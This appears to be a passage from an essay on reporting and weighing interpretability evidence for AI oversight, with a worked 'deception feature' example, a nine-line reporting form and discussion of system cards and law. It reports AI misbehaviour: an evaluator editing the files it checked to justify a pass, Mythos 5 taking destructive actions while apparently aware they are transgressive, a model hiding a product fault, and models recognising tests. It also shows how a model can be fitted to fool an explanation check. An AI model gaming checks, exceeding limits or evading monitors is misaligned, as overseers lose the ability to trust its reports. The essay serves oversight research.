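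Readers can catch some of these problems without running any code. An evaluator that saw only the written report agreed with human reviewers on 85% of the checks on whether the conclusions followed from the results, compared with 89% for an evaluator that could run the code. On checks of whether the results could be reproduced, the report-only evaluator agreed with reviewers just 26% of the time, while the one that could run the code agreed 81% of the time. Better reporting can therefore help readers spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the numbers, but someone has to run the code to check the numbers.

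### What the proposed remedies would catch

Suppose a team reports, "We found the model's deception feature, which encodes the intent to deceive and controls whether the model lies." The team had searched a sparse autoencoder for a feature that was more active when the model was prompted to lie than when it was prompted to be honest. Turning up this feature made false answers more common.

The overstated words are the easiest fault to catch. In the seven-item checklist from Joshi and colleagues, researchers write down what they measured, the grade of evidence their method provides, the grade their claim needs, and whether the method's grade is high enough. They also list the alternatives they have not ruled out, the conditions they varied, and the models and tasks the claim applies to. To meet it, the team would have to drop the word "controls" and stop implying that there is only one deception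 feature. But the checklist doesn't include a baseline, so the team could complete it without finding out whether a random feature would have done as well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting requirements that would catch the missing baseline. Researchers would define what they are explaining, report how much error the best explanation leaves, and check whether other explanations fit equally well. They would also give the uncertainty, compare the result with suitable controls such as a randomised network, and state the scope. Some of these comparisons need little computation even for a large model. For instance, researchers can shuffle the labels or randomly rotate the activity at one layer without retraining. The proposal doesn't prevent researchers from choosing a question that suits the explanation they prefer. The team could still test its feature only on lies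 the model was prompted to tell, as long as it disclosed this in the report.

Lin and Liu propose a rule to expose hidden assumptions. The abstract should state whether the claim is causal and, if it is, the strategy for identifying the cause. The main text should list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false. The team would have to state, for example, that it assumes the autoencoder's features are the model's real units. But the rule covers only causal claims, so it would not apply if the team wrote that the feature "is associated with deception", even if the feature responded only to role-play.

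The team may also be wrong to look for a single feature. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, because researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their tool examines. Deception might depend on a pattern spread over thousands of features, none of which means much alone. Hu and colleagues also ask how the parts depend on each other and what stays the same across different networks. They intend these questions to guide a series of studies, so the questions are too open-ended to use for judging whether one report is complete.

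None of these proposals helps with problems discovered after publication. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that each was partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines and a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed tests and criticisms at any time. If another group found that the deception feature also responds to villains in novels, readers of the original report could find out there. The platform would need many active users and does not have any yet.

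Lan and colleagues also use an invented audit to show why a report should name its measure. A hospital uses a model to label patients' descriptions of their symptoms as urgent or not, and researchers claim to have found the parts of the model responsible. The auditors approve of the prompts and baselines and can reproduce the main plots. But the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose that patching a part raises this from 20% to 30%, while "non-urgent" also rises from 20% to 30% because other words become less likely. The part looks important on the researchers' measure, but the model still doesn't favour "urgent" over "non-urgent". Readers would miss this if the report said only that patching "restored the behaviour".

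### One short form

Each proposal would miss something that another would catch, so the form below combines them. It has nine lines and fits on a page. All the numbers are invented.

| Line | Entry for the deception feature |
|---|---|
| Decision the result informs | Whether to use the feature to monitor Model M for deception after release |
| Exact claim | The feature is more active when a prompt tells the model to lie than when a prompt tells it to be honest. Turning it up makes false answers more common. |
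| Method and grade of evidence | Comparing activity on 1,000 answers, half of them kept back for testing (association). Steering on 400 factual questions, measured by the share of false answers (intervention). |
| Baseline | AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for counting words and 0.73 for the best feature in an untrained network. Steering raised false answers from 6% to 38%. Steering a random feature equally hard raised them to 21%. |
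| Scope | One version of Model M, one layer, one autoencoder, English prompts, and lies that a prompt ordered |
| Coverage, and of what | 10 of 200 known cases (5%) in which the model hid a product's fault without being told to, at a threshold that also flagged 2 of 200 honest answers |
| Rival explanations not excluded | The feature detects role-play or the instruction to lie. Turning it up makes the model less accurate, not more deceptive. |
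| Failed tests | Turning the feature off when a prompt ordered a lie reduced false answers only from 91% to 84%. A second autoencoder had no similar feature. |
| What would change the conclusion | The feature would be more useful if it caught most unordered deception in new data. It would be less so if it were just as active when the model plays a swindler who tells the truth. |

The decision comes first because evidence that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. This feature would be a reasonable starting point for further research but a poor monitor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that researchers may still be unable to control a behaviour reliably even after they have identified its mechanism and confirmed it with interventions. A report written to justify one use shouldn't leave readers to assume that it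 justifies others.

The claim should be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. If it has two parts that rest on different evidence, as here, each part needs its own grade. Otherwise readers may think the steering experiment confirms both parts.

Steering raised false answers by 32 percentage points, while the baseline, turning up a random feature, raised them by 15. Nearly half of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model and have no special connection to deception.

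A report should describe its scope in concrete terms. Mechanistic Validity asks for the model's name and size, the task and type of prompt, the method of removing parts, and the number of prompts and runs. It also asks researchers to name the conditions they haven't tested, which helps because few readers will notice that a list of tested languages omits Welsh, for example. It suggests four rival explanations that apply to many results: the part may do general work that many tasks need, the part may only accompany the cause, the result may come from the network's design rather than anything it learned, or the result may depend on regularities in the prompts.

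The line for failed tests should include analyses that the team tried and dropped, because readers can't correct for the number of tests if they see only the one that worked. The line in this example also shows that the model can lie almost as often with the feature turned off, so other parts of the network must be able to produce lies.

### The sentence before and after

The original sentence was: "We found the model's deception feature, which encodes the intent to deceive and controls whether the model lies." After filling in the form, the team could write:

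"In Model M, one autoencoder feature was more active when a prompt told the model to lie than when a prompt told it to be honest (AUROC 0.94, compared with 0.89 for counting words). Turning the feature up made false answers more common, but turning up a random feature had nearly half the effect. The feature caught only 5% of the cases in which the model hid a fault without being told to, so we do not recommend it as a monitor."

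This is much longer, too long for a summary or a slide. A one-sentence version could be: "One feature in Model M was more active when prompts ordered lies, but it missed 95% of the unordered deception we tested." That is only a few words longer than the original, and it still gives the most important fact to an overseer who reads nothing else.

The team should also drop the name "deception feature", because people will repeat it without the caveats. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't label a part's role until interventions have tested that role, even if the part affects behaviour, contains readable information about a concept and has reversible effects. Until those tests are done, the team should call it "feature 4127".

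### Objections

Some researchers will object that forms burden exploratory work, where people follow hunches and most ideas fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and exempts work meant to generate hypotheses, and Joshi and colleagues say their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploration. The exemption is sensible, but it should end when somebody wants to use the result in a decision. A team exploring a model needs no form for its own notes, but if its finding goes into a file about whether to release the model, the team should either complete the form or write "exploratory, not tested" next to the finding.

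Lan and colleagues argue that it isn't too early to set standards, even though methods change quickly. They say that general approaches such as patching and steering have lasted while the details changed, and that guidelines can start small and change with experience. They point to biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum information that a report on a microarray experiment must include. The nine lines above don't prescribe any particular method, so they should also still apply when the tools change.

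The second objection is that strong wording is often a harmless convention. One paper in the audit by Joshi and colleagues claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm a network had learned. They counted this claim as overstated, even though several groups had replicated the findings, different methods gave consistent results, and the mathematical setting left little room for other explanations. Similarly, specialists who write "the circuit" may only mean the circuit they found.

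This is a good reason not to judge a paper's quality by how strongly it is worded. It is a weaker defence of the wording itself, because an overseer may not know the convention and can't tell from the phrase "the circuit" whether a result is well replicated or doubtful. A researcher with strong evidence loses nothing by describing it. "Three groups have reproduced this result" is more persuasive than "fully reverse-engineered", and the overseer can check it.

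The most serious objection is that researchers can fill in a form without thinking. Lin and Liu worry that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. An AI can also fill in a form plausibly in seconds. The agent that called a −4.2% result strong support would probably have completed one just as confidently. AI checkers also need supervision. In early runs, Bai and colleagues' evaluator sometimes broke its instructions by editing the files it was checking to justify a pass.

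Asking for written entries instead of ticks helps a little, and it also suits mixed evidence, which Bai and colleagues found hard to fit into yes-or-no answers. A simple test for boilerplate is whether an entry could go into a different report unchanged. For example, "Other mechanisms may contribute" could go into any interpretability report. A more useful entry is "The feature may detect role-play", which is specific to this result and gives the next researcher a hypothesis to test.

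Some lines of the form are also better written by people outside the team. The team that found the feature has spent months thinking of it as a deception feature, so it is poorly suited to coming up with rival explanations. A colleague who did not work on the project could write the line on rival explanations after an afternoon with the data, and could rerun the main experiment at the same time. The form should include that colleague's name and what they reran.

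## Deciding how much weight a report should carry

Even when a report states its limits carefully, the person making the decision may not see them, because other people summarise the report and then argue from the summary. In 2023, a claim about interpretability reached the US government, and later the UK Parliament, with no mention of its limits.

### A problem "resolved"

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, wrote to President Biden about AI policy and later sent a statement to the UK Parliament. Both documents addressed the worry that AI models are "black boxes" whose logic nobody can see. The firm wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue," ensuring the integrity of open-source models, but it didn't name the advancements.

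*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the reaction. Neel Nanda said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". The statement's signatories included Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack later said he hadn't proofread the statement and called the claim "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, also admitted under pressure that it wasn't true. The book isn't neutral about AI companies, but these two admissions settle that the claim was false. According to the page, nobody is known to have corrected the record with either government.

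The firm's conclusion wouldn't have followed even if researchers could interpret every model perfectly. Anyone who downloads an open-source model can retrain it to do something harmful, and being able to interpret the retrained model doesn't prevent that. An official without technical knowledge could have asked which advances the firm meant, which models they worked on and who had checked them. The signers' fame may have made such questions seem unnecessary, but at least one signer hadn't read the statement closely.

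### A flat line and unequal prices

A company can also show an overseer a genuine plot of a real model and still mislead. Huang and Hooker, who work on insurance and statistics, studied *partial dependence plots*, which insurers use to show how a model's predictions vary with one fact about a customer. To find the plot's value at age 20, the insurer changes every customer's age to 20, leaves everything else alone, and averages the model's predictions:

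PD(20) = (*f*(20, *x*₁) + … + *f*(20, *x*ₙ)) / *n*,

where *f* is the model and *x*ᵢ is everything else about customer *i*. Some of the resulting customers couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old who has been driving for 30 years. A dishonest developer can change the model's predictions for these people without affecting anyone real.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and the following prices:

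| Driver | Real customers | Original price | Price after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, little experience | 450 | $900 | $900 |
| Age 50, little experience | 50 | $600 | $600 |
| Age 20, 30 years' experience | 0 | $900 | $300 |
| Age 50, 30 years' experience | 500 | $600 | $600 |

The original plot shows $900 at age 20 and $600 at age 50. After the change, the value at age 20 is the average of 500 predictions of $900 and 500 of $300, which is $600. The plot is now flat, so the model appears not to use age, but every real customer pays the same as before.

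Huang and Hooker report the same effect in a model that predicts insurance claims. After they modified the model, the plot looked neutral on driver age, but the predictions for real policyholders were largely unchanged. Huang and Hooker recommend comparing the model's outputs for real groups of customers. In the invented example, this comparison exposes the problem, since inexperienced drivers pay $900 at 20 and $600 at 50.

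The experiment shows that such a model is possible, not that insurers are using one. Huang and Hooker built theirs on purpose, but a developer could get a similar result by accident. If training penalises a sloping plot, the easiest way to flatten it is to change predictions for people who don't exist, because that doesn't reduce accuracy on real data. The model would then be fitted to the test used to check it, much as banks fitted loan pools to the rating agencies' copulas.

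Partial dependence plots are much simpler than the methods researchers use on language models, but patching and steering can also put a network into states it never reaches in normal use. An overseer should therefore ask to see how the model behaves on realistic inputs alongside any explanation.

### Interpretability in release documents

AI companies present this evidence in several ways. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools. This modest wording suits methods that produce leads for people to follow up.

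The summary *White-Box Interpretability* describes further work in the April card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic derived patterns of activity for emotions by comparing the model's activity on stories about characters who felt them. Adding the patterns for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and adding those for negative emotions made them rarer. According to the summary, Anthropic also decoded internal activity into sentences, and treated a concept as well supported if it kept appearing at different points in a text. Repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same tool can make the same mistake each time.

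None of this appears to have decided what happened to the model, which Anthropic held back because of its hacking ability. The company planned to use the card's findings when releasing later models. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi contrasts this known danger with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back as a precaution because it didn't know what the model could do.

More alarmingly, the June card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. If so, clearer instructions may not solve the problem, because the model already represents these actions as wrong.

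"Aware" is a strong word, though. If a prompt forbids deleting files, the model's activity may represent the prohibition whether or not the model obeys it. Running the same analysis on cases where the model obeyed would provide a useful baseline. Anthropic still deployed Fable 5. The overall verdict in the card's summary, that Mythos 5 is about as well aligned as the earlier Opus 4.8, comes from tests of behaviour.

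OpenAI admits in its September card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's *monitorability* is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitorability is how easily an observer can detect bad behaviour from what a model writes and does. OpenAI also says that its alignment tests are limited because models may recognise them as tests. It released Astra with a monitoring system on all external uses where the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost". Readers can give some weight to these admissions because they make the product look worse. But they are also a reason to rely less on the monitoring system, since Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

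In these documents, interpretability mostly adds detail to judgements that rest on other evidence. That limits the harm a wrong explanation can do, but a reader who sees pages of interpretability analysis may think the decision depended on it.

### What the law requires

Most legal duties to explain an AI system concern decisions about individuals. In the United States, rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 require lenders to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that telling applicants their score was too low isn't enough. They consider the rule workable because it is so narrow.

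The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. When Chung and colleagues wrote, lawyers still disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually used, and that giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough.

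The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and phases in its duties over several years. For high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, override it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article sets a standard for how faithful an explanation must be.

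Chung and colleagues fear that without such standards, explanation will become a "box-ticking" exercise. They expect companies to invest heavily in explainable models to limit their legal risk, "even if such models do not actually improve accuracy or safety". A regulator can easily check that a company has supplied an explanation, but needs experts and access to the system to check whether the explanation is faithful.

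This was a prediction rather than a finding, and parts of it are out of date. President Trump revoked the US executive order that the paper discusses, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability that would have given companies a strong reason to publish explanations. The Austrian ruling also makes token compliance harder, because a plausible story doesn't count as an account of what the agency "actually used". But the customer still can't check the explanation, just as the rejected borrower who is told about "employment stability" can't.

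These rules don't cover how an overseer should judge a general-purpose model before release. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that governments should make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models, but shouldn't yet require any particular test. He thought it wasn't even clear what a law mandating tests should require. California's disclosure law, SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments but lets them choose what evidence to use.

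### Do caveats work?

The best evidence suggests that researchers can include caveats in a report without losing much of their readers' trust. Van der Bles and others (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, in which some readers saw facts and figures with a statement of uncertainty and others saw them without one. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements, such as saying that there is some uncertainty, caused most of the fall, and numerical ranges caused little or none.

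That study measured trust, so it doesn't show whether caveats improve people's judgement. In an experiment by Kim and others (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. This was apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

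Both studies attached the warning to a fact or an answer. There is much less evidence on how readers respond when they learn how accurate an *explanation* is, which is what an interpretability report should tell them. The closest result may be the maze experiment in which the explanation changed colour where it crossed a wall. That worked very well on a few people, but it showed them exactly where the mistake was.

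A different problem with general caveats is that they apply to good and bad methods alike. "Our methods may miss some problems" is true of a method that misses one unsafe model in ten and of one that misses eight in ten, so it wouldn't have corrected the overconfident reader of the clean report. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon but couldn't replace rare experts. One reader might take "some uncertainty" to mean 95% confidence and another 60%.

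A report should state its caveat as a number in the same sentence as the finding, because a summary is less likely to drop it there. For example, "We found nothing, using a method that misses 80% of unsafe models" is hard to quote misleadingly without visibly cutting the sentence.

### Four views on weight

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) would give attempts to reverse-engineer networks very little weight. They argue that the field has repeatedly produced exciting findings and that none has held up over time. Their examples include saliency maps, BERT's neurons, sparse autoencoders and a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. In that study, months of work identified parts of the model that seemed to do one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

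They also argue that the failures result from the difference in size between a model and its explanation. A large model takes up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. The explanation has to leave things out, and it will usually leave out the unusual cases, where the risks tend to be.

The compression argument is strong against claims to have explained a whole model but weaker against narrow claims, since a short explanation can be right about one behaviour. "None" is also too sweeping, because several groups have replicated the work on how small networks learn modular addition. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer methods that study patterns across many neurons, which Hendrycks helped develop. Those methods need the same baselines and tests on new data.

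Amodei is far more optimistic. He compares the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, and he would "bet strongly" on reaching it within five to ten years. Anthropic's target is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He acknowledges that the company had found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, perhaps 3% of the total, since he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. His forecast is a reason to fund the research, but it gives no extra weight to a report written before such a scan exists.

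Nanda once thought interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but by 2025 had changed his mind. He now expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to be highly reliable for AI systems much more intelligent than people. He would use both, as imperfect layers of defence that might fail in different ways.

That last condition determines how much an extra layer adds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe. Behavioural tests catch 70 of the unsafe models, an interpretability check catches 20, and neither flags a safe model.

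| Unsafe models the interpretability check catches | Unsafe models that pass both | Chance that a model passing both is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that the tests also catch | 30 | 96.8% |
| 20 at random | 24 | 97.4% |
| 20 that the tests miss | 10 | 98.9% |

The check has a 20% detection rate in every row, but it adds nothing in the top row and removes two thirds of the remaining danger in the bottom row. An overseer should therefore ask which faults a method catches that less resource-intensive tests miss, because the overall detection rate doesn't show this.

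Potts (2025), a sympathetic critic, thinks it wiser to "proceed claim by claim" than to dismiss a whole field. His reason, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, is that he has watched neural networks go from a joke to the centre of AI. But he concedes that he can't point to a clear success for interpretability in safety. When a version of GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither circuit analysis nor a warning from the model's internals played a part.

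Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on large, diverse teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave. He would invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects this kind of testing to start failing as the stakes rise.

Some results deserve a good deal of weight when each claim is judged separately. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a 2024 demonstration by the research lab Transluce, in which a small Llama model repeatedly gave 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The neurons that responded most strongly were labeled as relating to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, and in dates and verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model got the answer right. Suppressing random neurons would have been a useful comparison, but anyone could see the answer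 change without trusting the labels.

The four disagree mostly about how much to invest in interpretability and how far it can go. Their views on a release decision today are much closer. Even Amodei thought the practice was too undeveloped to mandate, and none of the other three positions would justify approving a dangerous model mainly because its internals looked fine.

### Questions for the overseer

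*Would an unsafe model have produced this report too?* Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of this report if safe / chance of this report if unsafe).

An overseer who is 90% confident that a model is safe has odds of 9 to 1, and needs 19 to 1 to reach 95%. To raise the odds that far, a clean report must be at least 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If safe models get a clean report 95% of the time, unsafe ones must get one no more than 45% of the time. Catching six planted faults out of six would just about establish that, since at 95% confidence the method could still miss up to 39% of such faults. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. If the researchers have no figures for these rates, the overseer should assume that the report has barely changed the odds.

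When a report is alarming, the overseer should ask whether a safe model would have led to the same report. If Mythos 5 had shown the same signs of "awareness" while obeying its instructions, the finding would mean much less.

When asked what they did not examine, researchers tend to give a general list of limitations. An overseer will learn more by asking them to name the most dangerous behaviour their method could not have detected.

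*Who tried to refute it?* The word "review" covers very different kinds of work. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compares Anthropic's June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the card is, but doesn't evaluate the models. This is useful, but it can't show whether an explanation is right. For that, someone outside the team needs access to the model and a reason to look for counterexamples. If nobody has tried, the overseer can ask for a test before deciding.

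If the decision would be the same without the explanation, as was apparently the case for Mythos Preview, mistakes in the explanation matter less, and nobody should cite it afterwards as a reason for the decision. If the decision depends on the explanation, a doubtful result may justify a short delay while researchers check it, but it shouldn't tip the decision towards release.

People are bad at judging what influenced them, so an organisation could test how much the interpretability section affects a release decision by giving one reviewer the full file and another the same file without that section. If only the first reviewer would release the model, the researchers should retest the section's claims before anyone approves the release.
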